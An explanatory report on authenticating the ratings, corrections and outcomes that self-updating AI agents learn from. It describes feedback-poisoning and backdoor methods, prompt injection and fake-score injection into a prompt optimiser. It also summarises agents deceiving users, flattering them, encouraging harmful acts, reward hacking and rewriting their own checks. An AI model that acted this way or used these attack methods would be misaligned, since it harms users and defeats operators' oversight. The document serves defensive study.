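# Authenticating the feedback that AI agents learn from after deployment

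## How deployed agents learn from feedback, and what it means to authenticate it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task over many steps, reading files, running commands and calling other software. In many agents, the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, stay fixed after release. Operators of other agents collect ratings, replies, test results and records of past tasks after release, and a learning process uses these to change the agent. Any reward, rating, correction, test result or outcome label that such a process uses is a *feedback signal*. The lasting change that results is an *update*.

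Authenticating feedback means checking where it came from and whether it has been altered since it was sent, before the agent learns from it. Banks run similar checks on payments, and software distributors on program updates. Learning agents need these checks because the effects of a false signal can persist, as *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) explains. An attack on a fixed agent ends when the session resets, but an agent that learns can write the attacker's text into its memory, its weights or a new tool, and carry it into later work. In the paper's tests on Hermes, an open-source framework whose agents modify themselves by design, all 40 attacks persisted. Tests on one framework are weak evidence for a general rate, though the mechanism is not unique to Hermes.

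### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent, and the company behind it trained a model called Composer for that agent. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026), Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described how the company was retraining Composer on users' reactions. In reinforcement learning (RL), each action the model takes receives a number called a *reward*, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that actions with high rewards become more likely.

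The cycle begins on the user's machine, where code inside the editor turns the user's actions into data. Cursor's servers collect billions of tokens (fragments of words) from interactions with the current version of the model and convert them into rewards. The trainer then calculates how to adjust all the weights. Cursor runs a set of tests on the updated model before release, because it may be worse than its predecessor in some unexpected way. One of the tests is CursorBench, which Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes as a benchmark of real software engineering problems in large codebases, including Cursor's own. If the tests show no significant regression, Cursor releases the new version, or checkpoint. The process takes about five hours, so users can encounter several versions of Composer in one day.

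The speed matters statistically because feedback is most useful when it is about the model currently being trained ("on-policy" data) and less useful when it is about an earlier version. Even with on-policy data, Jackson and colleagues found the objective noisy and needed large batches to make progress.

Cursor also trains Composer in simulated coding environments, but it adds live users because a computer is much easier to simulate than the person directing it. The loop's value therefore comes from the users, the only part of it that Cursor does not control.

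Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which serves different versions to different users and compares the results. The measure of agent edits that persist in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no error margins. The first two figures are also based on user behaviour and are closely related to the signals used to compute the rewards, so anything that distorted those signals could distort both the training and the evidence that it worked.

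SpaceX has since bought Cursor for $60 billion, completing the purchase in August 2026, according to The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the product became Grok Build on 30 November but kept the software that surrounds the model and runs the agent.

An earlier Cursor system makes the step from behaviour to number easier to see. Tab is a smaller model that guesses a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, a post from September 2025, take the case of a designer who wants a suggestion to appear only if it has at least a 25% chance of acceptance. The designer can assign a reward of 0.75 to an accepted suggestion, −0.25 to a rejected one and 0 to showing nothing. If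 the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

which is positive exactly when p is above 25%. Cursor's production reward was more complicated, taking account of the size of the suggestion among other things. Tab was handling over 400 million requests a day, and the model that came out of this training made 21% fewer suggestions, with an accept rate 28% higher.

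The same arithmetic can estimate the effect of forged feedback. Suppose someone could make one outcome in ten register as an acceptance, whatever the user did. If the true chance of acceptance is p, the apparent chance becomes 0.1 + 0.9p, which passes 25% once p passes about 17%. The model would learn to interrupt programmers with guesses that they want only about one time in six, without any change to the training code.

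### Reading a reply as a verdict

Cursor's rewards come from a pipeline that its engineers built around one product. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more general system that trains an agent on whatever follows each of its actions, such as a reply from the user, the output of a command, a changed screen or a test verdict. The main test case is OpenClaw, a personal agent that runs on the user's own device. The paper calls what follows an action the next-state signal, and the system extracts two kinds of information from it.

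One kind of feedback is evaluative. A separate server runs an *LLM judge*, a language model that scores another model's output. The system shows the judge the action and what followed, and asks several times whether the action went well. Each answer is +1, −1 or 0, and the majority answer becomes the reward. The judge treats a user having to ask again as a sign that the action went badly, and a passing test as a sign that it went well.

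The other is directive. If a user writes "you should have checked the file first", the message is both a complaint and an instruction. The judge decides whether the next state contains a usable correction and, if so, condenses it into a short hint. The system appends the hint to the original prompt and computes the probability that the same model would now give each token of its reply. The hinted copy acts as a teacher, and training moves the unhinted model's probabilities towards the teacher's, token by token, so that the model behaves more as it would have with the hint. Hints are rarer than votes, because a message like "thanks, looks good" contains no correction, but each hint carries far more information than a single number. OpenClaw-RL adds the two training objectives, with equal weight by default.

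Poor hints can destabilise training, so the system chooses among several candidates, picking the hint whose teacher's predictions best match the tokens already likely under the model. It also limits how much any one token's probability can influence training. These measures don't check who wrote the sentence the hint came from.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, played by a larger language model. A student wanted homework answers that did not look machine-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted warm comments. None of them stated the preference in the opening message. The measure was how many sessions passed before the agent's first reply suited the user three sessions in a row. When all three users shared one model, the combined method took 10.3 sessions on average, against 14.1 with votes alone and 29.7 with hints alone. When each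 user had a separate model, the combined method took 15.0.

These are simple matters of style, and the simulated users were consistent about them, so the figures describe learning from clean feedback. The figures still matter for security. The system ran a training step after every 16 samples, so one talkative user could fill a batch, whereas Cursor pools billions of tokens. When the student and teacher share an agent, what the student says also changes the agent for the teacher.

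Cursor used almost the same technique to train its commercial model Composer 2.5. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, gives the example of a long task in which the model calls a tool that does not exist. The trainer inserts a reminder at that point, listing the available tools, and shifts the model's output probabilities towards what they would have been with the reminder in place. Cursor constructs this hint itself, but OpenClaw-RL derives its hints from outside text, which lets outsiders influence what the model learns.

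### Kinds of feedback, and where an update lands

Feedback signals include ratings, votes and hints. The table lists the rest, including the *fitness score*, a number used to choose which existing version of an agent, prompt or program to keep. With a reward, by contrast, an algorithm adjusts the model to increase the reward it receives.

| Kind of feedback | Example | Immediate source |
|---|---|---|
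| Explicit rating | The thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks that went into the GPT-4o update OpenAI rolled back in April 2025 | A user |
| Implied approval | A programmer presses Tab, or leaves the agent's edit in place | A user, who may intend no verdict |
| Correction | "You should have checked the file first" | A user, or an error message |
| Test result | Composer 2.5 rebuilds a feature that an agent had deleted from a codebase, and the feature's tests pass | A test suite |
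| Fitness score | The CursorBench result that helps decide whether a checkpoint ships | A benchmark |
| Outcome label | A "success" mark on the log of a finished task, from which the agent later writes a skill | A checking program, an LLM judge or a user |

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, sort feedback by its source instead: people, the task environment, AI judges, and evaluators that change with experience. They treat the source of a signal and what it modifies as independent. This distinction is useful here because a single thumbs-up can raise a reward, add a line to a memory file, or do both, so an operator who knows who clicked still doesn't know what the click will change.

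Feedback can change several parts of an agent. Composer's rewards change its weights. Promptbreeder, a research system from Google DeepMind, mutates prompts and keeps those that score best on sample problems. Reflexion, another research agent, writes criticisms of its own failed attempts into memory and reads them before trying again. Voyager, which plays Minecraft, saves successful programs as reusable skills, and many current agents keep such skills as files of instructions or code. Gödel Agent rewrites the code that governs its own behaviour.

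Where an agent stores what it learns matters most when something has gone wrong. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into its model and its scaffold, meaning the prompts, memory, tools and control logic around the model. Scaffold changes are typically faster and easier to reverse, while changes to the model's weights are slower and more stable. Lin and colleagues point out that nobody can roll back weight changes precisely. An operator can reinstall an older checkpoint, but then loses everything honest users have taught the model since. Deleting a bad line from a memory file is much easier, if the operator can tell which line is bad. That requires *provenance*, a record of where a piece of data came from and what has happened to it since.

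### Six questions about one thumbs-up

Provenance for feedback starts with the *feedback record*, the stored form of a signal. A complete record holds who gave the feedback, which output it was about, the verdict, the time and the channel. For example, a developer named Ines asks a coding agent to repair a function that reads dates. The agent rewrites the function in its third reply, and she glances at the code and clicks thumbs-up. The record holds her account, a reference to the third reply, a verdict of +1, the time 14:05 and the editor's button as the channel. An operator who wants to rely on this record must establish five things, and any one of them can be false while the other four are true.

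*Who sent it?* A colleague who has Ines's access key might submit the vote in her name. The patch may be excellent and the rest of the record correct, but the vote doesn't record Ines's opinion. *Origin authentication* establishes which person, program or key produced a record. Often it can identify only the key, so a record made with a stolen key still passes the check.

*Was it altered?* Ines clicks thumbs-down, and a faulty or hostile program between her editor and the training server changes the −1 to +1. The record still came from her, but it has lost its *integrity*, the property of being unchanged since its source produced it.

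Feedback needs *binding*, a verifiable link to the particular interaction it judges. Suppose Ines approved the agent's third reply, and in its fourth the agent deleted a test that kept failing. If the record of her approval names only the session, the trainer could credit it to the fourth reply because that is the latest, even though nobody has forged or altered anything. OpenClaw-RL supplies part of this link by attaching a session identifier to every request, so that the server can assign each turn to the right conversation.

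*Is it fresh?* Suppose someone copies the valid record and submits it 200 times. Every copy has the right account, verdict and reply, so a learner that counts records would count 200 approvals when Ines gave one. Security engineers call this a replay. Cursor's preference for on-policy data would tend to screen out votes on retired checkpoints, but not a copy sent ten minutes after the original, because that copy concerns the current checkpoint.

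A source's *authority* is its permission to change particular parts of an agent. Suppose the system responds to Ines's approval by adding a rule, "replace hand-written date code with this library", to a skill file that every customer's agent loads. Her vote is authentic in every respect covered so far, but she has no authority to set policy for other customers.

When an update works, it is easy to overlook whether it was authorized. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) separate steps that many systems combine: the agent performs a task, feedback arrives, and the system proposes candidate updates, selects one and commits it. In their model, selection depends on both an estimate of how useful a candidate is and a condition representing safety and permission. Usefulness alone is therefore not enough, or in their words, "Utility Does Not Authorize Promotion".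 They also distinguish permission to store information from permission to let it influence later decisions, so a system may keep Ines's comment on file without treating it as an instruction. Meeting the condition shows only that an update complies with the controls the designers thought to include.

A sixth question is whether the judgement is true or honest, and good answers to the other five don't settle it. Ines may have missed that the new function fails on 29 February, or she may dislike the vendor and approve bad code on purpose. In both cases the agent learns the wrong lesson from an authentic record. An inauthentic vote can also be correct, since the colleague with her key may have cast one that any competent reviewer would endorse.

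An agent can learn something false even from records that are all true. In *SkillPoison* (2026), the attacker targets an agent that writes skills from logs of tasks it completed successfully. The attacker cannot change the agent's actions, its outputs or the verification results, and can only choose a limited number of genuine successes for the agent to learn from and attach notes to them. The attacker wants the agent to write a skill that applies some behaviour outside the setting where it was right. For example, Ines's agent could learn a general habit of skipping tests from a dozen real successes in which skipping a slow test did no harm. Even careful checks of each record would not reveal the problem, because it lies in which records were selected.

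A thumbs-up is also the easy case, because someone deliberately expressed a view, which doesn't happen with implied approval. When an editor reports that the agent's change is still in the codebase an hour later, origin authentication can establish which installation sent the report, but not whether the programmer liked the change or even noticed it. A correction drawn from conversation also has to be interpreted. The trainer in OpenClaw-RL acts on the judge's interpretation of a message, so a full account of the signal needs both the message and the interpretation, along with the source of each.

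### Where an attacker can stand

The six questions apply differently to different attackers, depending on where they stand in the loop.

A rater has an account and gives feedback through the normal channel. Origin, integrity, binding and freshness may all hold even when the rater is dishonest, because the rater did send that verdict about that output. One party can also run many accounts and present them as different people. Confirming each account separately does not expose these *Sybil identities*.

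Someone without an account can still influence the agent by writing content that it reads. A web page, a code comment or a support ticket can carry a *prompt injection*, text that a model wrongly treats as an instruction or a fact from a trusted party. Such text can have a longer-lasting effect on agents that learn. *Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning* (2026) cites two earlier attacks, MemoryGraft and Zombie Agents, in which outside content entered an agent's lasting memory through the normal process for writing memories. OpenClaw-RL may be open to another attack because it counts a tool's output as a next state. A page that the agent fetches could therefore contain text that the judge treats as praise or a correction.

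Contributors supply the task logs, often called trajectories, from which an agent learns. The typical attack by a contributor is *poisoning*, supplying data meant to teach a learner behaviour its operator does not want. *When Experience Becomes Instruction* (2026) models a contributor who is legitimate but untrusted. This attacker can read the public skills and submit k of the n logs in a batch. They cannot see the other logs, the filters or the prompt that turns logs into skills, and cannot edit a skill directly. Repetition makes the attack more likely to succeed, because a behaviour that recurs across several logs looks like established practice.

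*SkillJack* (2026) likewise assumes the attacker cannot write to the skill library. It lists three ways a false record might reach the agent: content planted where the agent will read it, a pool of experience that several parties share, and a compromised dataset. The agent's own software then turns the record into a skill. The MINJA attack planted malicious records in an agent's memory just by sending it queries, which any ordinary user can do.

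The operator of a scoring service controls how evidence becomes a reward. OpenClaw-RL runs its judge on a separate server so that scoring does not slow the agent down, and the judge can be a different, stronger model. Anyone who runs that server, or breaks into it, could change the reward on every turn for every user without altering any messages. Signing users' messages would not prevent this, because the trainer gets the reward from the judge's vote, which those signatures do not cover.

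Finally, the agent itself can corrupt the feedback without malice or outside involvement, as in the reward hacking that Jackson and colleagues observed in Composer. Some systems formally give the agent a role in its own assessment, such as self-rewarding language models, which generate and score their own training examples. Lin and colleagues observe that agents that can rewrite their own code can also change the verification logic. A record may therefore pass a check only because the agent had already rewritten that check.

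## What a genuine account can do with dishonest ratings

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found that a rater with one ordinary account could teach a shared model something false through votes alone, at least when the model was small. Such a rater looks like the weakest of these attackers, because they can only write prompts and rate the model's answers, and thousands of other people are rating answers too. The version of the paper at the 2026 ICLR conference added tests in which the model answers in its own words. In those tests, the attack worked well for insecure computer code and poorly for false facts.

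### Turning a vote into a lesson

The operator keeps a log of triples (x, y, f), where x is a prompt, y is the model's response and f is the user's vote, +1 or −1, and periodically retrains the model on the log. The attacker chooses x and f, but y always comes from the model, and every record is authentic. Earlier poisoning research mostly gave the attacker more power, such as the ability to write the response that the trainer treats as preferred.

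The restriction on y is weaker than it looks, because a user can get a model to output almost anything by asking for it. The attacker writes a prompt that contains two statements, one ordinary and one false, and tells the model to output one of them at random. The attacker then upvotes the false statement whenever it appears and downvotes the ordinary one.

Most of the experiments retrain the model with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method that learns from single thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. Training tries to reduce a number called the loss, which for one record is

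1 − σ(fβ[r − z]), where r = log(π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)).

Here π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the model now gives response y to prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) is the same probability for a frozen copy made before training, so r measures how much more likely training has made the response. z is the average of r over all the responses the model might give to that prompt. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the loss reacts. After an upvote, the loss falls as r rises, so training makes the response more likely, and after a downvote training makes it less likely, in both cases regardless of whether the response is true.

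A simplified calculation shows why the attacker wants a random choice. Suppose the model gives the false statement with probability p and the ordinary one otherwise. At the start of training, an upvote on the false statement raises its log-odds in proportion to 1 − p, and a downvote on the ordinary statement raises them in proportion to p. Weighting each case by how often it occurs gives an expected push per vote proportional to

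p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p),

which is largest when p is one half. At p = 0.01 the false statement hardly ever appears for the attacker to reward, and at p = 0.99 the vote has almost nothing left to increase. In both cases the push is about 4% of its maximum.

The attacker also needs the false answer to reach people who never type such an odd prompt. Hillel and colleagues therefore tried ending the attack prompt with the question that ordinary users would ask. The model uses the same weights for both prompts, so making the false answer more likely after the attack prompt also makes it somewhat more likely after the question alone.

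### What the model learned

In the main experiment, the researchers trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on 2,000 examples. Of these, 200 carried the attacker's votes and were about imaginary animals, such as a jungle creature called a wag. The other 1,800 came from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset that stood in for honest users. The researchers then showed the model two statements about the animal, the attacker's and one that the model might have made before the attack.

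Zephyr chose the attacker's statement 5% of the time before training and 51% afterwards. Adding the ordinary question to the attack prompts raised the rate to 65%. For comparison, the researchers inserted the plain question directly into the training data with the false answer marked as good, which produced a rate of 97%. Even then, the model's score on a short general-knowledge exam fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%, so a routine check of its abilities would not have revealed the change.

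A model that guesses between two options scores 50% on average, so a model at 51% has lost its earlier confidence and one at 65% leans towards the falsehood. A multiple-choice question also shows the model the false statement, which a real user would seldom do. In the newer tests, the model answered without being shown any options, and GPT-4o judged whether the planted claim had influenced the reply. The table combines the results with figures from the *LLM Hypnosis* conference poster, whose open-ended results come from larger training sets.

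| What the attacker planted | Attacker's access | Multiple choice | Open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary animals | Training data | 97% | 93% |
| Imaginary animals | Prompts and votes | 65% | 11% |
| False financial news | Prompts and votes | 86.7% | 8% |

Even with 5,000 poisoned examples in a set of 10,000, the open-ended rate reached only 16%. Zephyr mostly gave the answers it would have given before. The votes therefore made it more likely to accept a falsehood it was shown, but much less often led it to state one on its own.

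The results for code were different, and they are the most worrying in the paper for an agent that writes software. The researchers asked for a Python program that fetches data from a web service, and rewarded versions with a setting that turns off certificate checking, the step that confirms the program has reached the real server. They poisoned 40% of the training examples, a larger share than before. In open-ended generation, 60% of the programs contained the flaw. One likely reason is that the unsafe setting adds only a few characters to a program the model was going to write anyway, whereas the claim about wags requires a whole sentence that it would otherwise hardly ever produce.

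The effect also depends on the training method. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred to the other. Under DPO the effect was only 11% in multiple choice and 5% in open-ended answers. The ICLR abstract correctly reports that the effects persist under both DPO and KTO, but omits that they are much smaller under DPO. Ordinary thumbs buttons produce single votes rather than pairs, so KTO more closely matches the data operators collect.

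### Why honest votes did not wash it out

Honest feedback from many users may not outweigh dishonest feedback from one. Hillel and colleagues varied the number of poisoned examples from 0 to 1,000 and the number of ordinary ones from 0 to 10,000. With 10,000 ordinary examples, the model still chose the false statement 73% of the time, even though at most one in eleven examples was poisoned.

The researchers' explanation is that the honest feedback was "largely orthogonal" to the attack, meaning that it pushed the weights in unrelated directions. The 10,000 honest votes concerned recipes, essays and homework, or whatever else people had asked about. None concerned wags, so none counteracted the attack. In film ratings, by contrast, 10,000 honest scores would outweigh 200 dishonest ones because they all go into the same average.

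The training procedure also suggests that adding honest examples would leave the poisoned examples' combined contribution to the model's updates roughly the same. The trainer processed 33 examples at a time, so 200 poisoned examples among 2,000 came to about three per batch over some 60 batches. With 8,000 more honest examples, there would be about 300 batches, with fewer than one poisoned example in each on average, but each poisoned example would still have the same weight within its batch.

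That reasoning depends on a fixed batch size. An operator that pools feedback into very large batches, as Cursor does, gives each vote less weight and might get more of the dilution that people expect. Hillel and colleagues did not test such a system.

In larger experiments on a different kind of attack, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights from scratch. The attack was meant to make the models produce gibberish whenever they were given a certain phrase. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, while 100 were too few. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training data.

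Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned two finished models, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-3.5-turbo, to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. They also found that attacks needed more poisoned examples when many of them were in the same batch, perhaps because a model has to train on poisoned examples in a certain number of separate steps. That would favour operators who use large batches. But in all these experiments the attacker wrote the training text, which a rater cannot do, so the figure of 250 does not apply to votes.

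### Would a larger model resist?

Hillel and colleagues tried the attack prompts on GPT-5, which gave the false statement 43% of the time, close to the even split that the attack needs. This shows that a much stronger model will follow the instructions. They did not train GPT-5 on the resulting votes, so it is unknown whether the votes would change what it later tells other people. The researchers repeated the training on Qwen 2.5-7B, but that model is about the same size as Zephyr. They also note that commercial operators may already filter out such feedback.

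Other poisoning attacks give little reason to rely on model size for protection. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) poisoned preference data for 21 models with up to 14 billion weights. In one attack, they edited preferred responses to mention a brand or a political topic, and measured how much more often the trained model mentioned it after a trigger. The average increase was under 1 percentage point for Yi-1.5-9b and about 82 points for the larger Qwen-1.5-14b. In the Llama-2 family, the larger model was less affected, with an increase of 12 points for Llama-2-13b compared with 67 for Llama-2-7b.

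Given this spread, results from Zephyr may also not generalise, since another model of the same size might be far easier or harder to influence. Fu and colleagues found that the effect grew with the logarithm of the poisoned share. This does not contradict the finding that the effect depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share, because the two rise together in a dataset of fixed size.

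The vote attack was also narrow in content, covering two imaginary animals, four false headlines and one coding flaw. The results show that a person with no special access can change a model's behavior through votes, but they are too limited to estimate how many votes it would take to do this to a current commercial model.

### When the raters are honest

Votes can also mislead a learner when nobody is attacking it. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believes that together these changes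 weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Votes sometimes favour agreeable answers, so they probably made the shift larger, though OpenAI did not measure how much each change contributed.

The checks before release did not stop it. The results of OpenAI's standard tests looked good, but none of the tests that governed release measured sycophancy. In the A/B test, users seemed to like the new model. Thumbs votes are among the measures OpenAI uses in these tests, so the evaluation shared a weakness with the training, as Cursor's did. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because users had responded well. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It then committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems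 even when the A/B results look good.

Identity checks would not have helped here. The votes could all have come from real people giving sincere opinions about the responses they saw, and there was no group of dishonest accounts to remove.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report from Meta on 15 versions of a social chatbot for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, describes some ways sincere votes can mislead. Meta trained a model to predict whether a user would click thumbs-up. Its predictions agreed closely with the company's main measure of quality but were unsafe as a direct training target. Users often gave no vote when the chatbot asked a clarifying question, then clicked once it gave a concrete answer, so the predictor scored long answers above useful questions. Users also tended to click at the end of a conversation, where thanks and compliments are common, so the predictor learned to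 give flattery high scores.

Both cases are, loosely, failures of binding. The record correctly links the click to the last message, but the user may be approving the whole conversation or just saying goodbye. A signature cannot resolve this, because the click itself is ambiguous. Meta now uses the predictor only as an additional score when ranking candidate responses for training data, and does not train the chatbot to maximise it.

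*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks at conversations with Anthropic's model Claude that could disempower users, for instance by distorting their picture of reality. Users gave these conversations a higher proportion of thumbs-up votes than conversations in general. The votes covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a better answer. Still, an operator who trained on such votes could reward conversations that harm the people who liked them.

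### Agents that learn whom to please

An agent can learn which users are worth deceiving, which goes further than flattering everyone. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed this with simulated users. In each round, the agent held thousands of conversations, and a second model rated them from the user's point of view. The best-rated sixteenth received a thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth a thumbs-down. The researchers trained the agent on those votes with KTO, then repeated the process with the updated agent.

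The agent was Llama-3-8B, which had already been safety-trained. In one scenario, it had to book travel with a tool that always failed without the user seeing. Admitting the error earned poor ratings, so the agent learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, it acted as a therapist to people who wanted approval for drug use, violence or theft, and within a few rounds of training it was encouraging them.

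Not all real therapy users would reward an agent for encouraging harmful behaviour, so the researchers made only some users gullible. Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the agent learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It recognised the gullible users from descriptions of their character and history, and still targeted them when those descriptions no longer called them gullible.

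The other 98% of users did not dilute the lesson, because their feedback taught the agent how to treat people like themselves. Honest votes failed to dilute the attack on Zephyr for much the same reason. In a summary of the experiments, the researchers argue that the absolute number of exploitable examples probably matters more than the fraction. By comparison, they say, a model can learn about Paris without 5% of its training text being about Paris.

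Two obvious remedies did little. Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety data into the training data, up to 75% of the total, and the harmful behaviour remained while scores on public safety tests improved. They also used GPT-4o-mini to filter out harmful conversations before training. In the booking scenario this stopped the lying, but the agent learned to talk users out of making the trip. In the therapy scenario the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, but the agent learned the behaviour from milder ones that passed. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not distinguish the agent trained with 2% gullible users from the original.

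These models are small by current standards, although the problem also appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. The larger uncertainty is that another model simulated every user, so the experiments show what training will do if some people give this kind of feedback, but not how many people do.

### What knowing the rater changes

If the operator knows which account cast each vote, it can limit a dishonest rater's influence by capping the votes each account contributes. The attack on Zephyr used 200 poisoned examples. With a cap of five votes per account per training cycle, the attacker would need 40 accounts, or one account and 40 cycles. At five hours per cycle, as at Cursor, 40 cycles take only a little over eight days. Training on honest feedback during that time might weaken the effect, as further clean training slowly weakened some of the backdoors that Souly and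 colleagues planted. A cap discards feedback from the most active honest users, and it fails if one person can easily open 40 accounts.

None of these experiments tests a cap. The closest result is a mathematical guarantee in *Tuning without Peeking* (2025), which applies to a different training method that the paper calls retrofitting. If an attacker controls m votes in each round, the probability that those votes change the final model is at most

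(2m + 1)b / √(2πs),

where s is the number of users and b depends on the training run. To have a significant effect, the attacker must control roughly √s/b votes per round. With b fixed, a service that grows from 10,000 users to a million becomes ten times harder to attack in votes, even though the share of votes the attacker needs falls to a tenth. The guarantee holds against an attacker with unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the system. It assumes a limit on m, however, and an operator can enforce one only by knowing which votes come from the same person. KTO offers no such guarantee.

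Account records also help after an attack. Once someone notices that the model describes wags as real, the operator can find the votes responsible, look up what else the account rated, and retrain from an earlier checkpoint without that account's ratings. The records help less in preventing an attack, because a vote for a false statement looks much like a vote for a true one until somebody checks the statement.

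When sincere users reward flattery, an operator has to correct for it with evidence other than their votes, such as tests for sycophancy or the expert judgements that OpenAI overrode. The operator could use account records to give less weight to ratings from users who seem easily pleased, but would first need an independent way to identify them.

In Williams and colleagues' experiments, the agent used information about raters to choose its targets. Paid annotators are harder to exploit in this way because the model usually has no information about the individual who will judge it. An operator who verifies raters therefore has a reason to keep the verification results out of the text the agent reads and in the training pipeline, where they can support caps and investigations. The agent could still learn a good deal about raters from what they reveal in conversation.

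## Text that passes itself off as feedback

A cap on each account's votes limits only feedback submitted as votes. In many learning systems, a language model also reads the feedback, either to rewrite a prompt or to turn a reply into a reward. That model receives the rating, the task and any tool output as one stream of text. Suppose a customer's message ends with "Score: 10", and the operator's software adds the real score, 2, below the agent's answer. A program that looks up the score field in a database gets 2, but a language model gets a passage containing both scores, with only the wording and layout to indicate which is real.

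Developers try to help a model tell sources of text apart with role tags, markers that their software places around the user's messages, the model's replies and the output of tools. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how much these tags affect a model's internal representation of who is speaking. They wrapped the same passages of web text in five kinds of tag and trained a simple classifier to recognise the tag from the model's internal activity. Since only the tags differed, the classifier could learn only their effects on that activity.

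They then ran the classifier on 200 real conversations with the users' messages tagged as tool output. It still gave a probability of 76–88% that the text came from a user, and never more than 20% that it came from a tool. The result held for four open models with 20 to 120 billion weights.

This confusion also predicted whether an agent would obey a hidden command. Ye and colleagues hid one command in web pages, using 212 different framings, and made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to send out a secret file. The success rate rose from 2% when the command registered least strongly as user text to 70% when it registered most strongly. The framings at the top of that scale all stated explicitly that the text came from the user. Ye and colleagues did not study ratings, but a forged score relies on the same weakness. The software that assembles feedback for a model also often marks its parts less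 carefully than a chat system does.

### From a fake score to a new system prompt

A prompt optimiser uses one language model to improve the instructions given to another. In *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) attacked an optimiser called TextGrad. GPT-4.1 both answered the queries and rewrote the instructions. The system prompt, which applies to every conversation, began as "You are a helpful assistant."

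At each step, GPT-4.1 answers ten queries under the current system prompt, and a separate reward model scores the answers for helpfulness. The optimiser reads the queries, answers and scores, then writes a new system prompt meant to raise the scores. The experiment ran for 50 steps, which is five passes through 100 training queries.

The attacker controls only the queries. They first send the system a variety of requests and note which ones tend to produce harmful answers. They then add a line formatted as feedback to each request, with a score of 10 for the dangerous ones and 0 for the less risky ones. When one of these queries appears in a batch, the optimiser reads the request, the fake score, the answer and then the genuine score. Across the batch, dangerous requests seem to score 10 and safer ones 0, so the optimiser writes instructions that favour answering the dangerous ones. In this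 experiment, the new system prompt had passages on "Fulfilling Sensitive or Controversial Requests" and "Minimizing Refusals". In a deployed product, that prompt would then apply to every other customer's conversations.

The forgery is obviously defective because the score is part of the query and so existed before the answer it seems to judge. Software that required every score to name a particular answer would reject it, but the optimiser received only the text.

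Zhao and colleagues measured the damage with HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, using 100 for training and keeping 300 for testing. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test requests that get a harmful answer. They report the highest rate reached during optimisation minus the rate at the start:

ΔASR = max(ASR₁, …, ASR_T) − ASR₀, where T is the number of steps.

They chose the maximum because there is no standard number of steps, so an operator might stop at the worst one. A maximum over 50 steps also picks up random peaks, so comparisons between experiments are more informative than any single figure.

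| What the attacker controls | Metric in use | Starting rate | Highest rate | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful queries | Helpfulness | 0.07 | 0.05 | −0.02 |
| Harmful queries | Correctness | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Harmful queries and the metric | Harmfulness, in place of helpfulness | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Queries with fake scores | Helpfulness | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Queries with fake scores | Correctness | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
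| Fake scores in 10% of the data | Helpfulness | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Fake scores, with each query's boundary marked | Helpfulness | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.07 |

(Some increases differ by 0.01 from the rates beside them because of rounding.)

Harmful queries without forged feedback made the system slightly safer. After the first batch, the optimiser rewrote the prompt to refuse such requests, although its instructions mentioned only helpfulness. This protection depended on the helpfulness score, which apparently also rewarded some caution. When Zhao and colleagues replaced that score with one for correctness, the same queries alone raised the harmful rate by 0.18.

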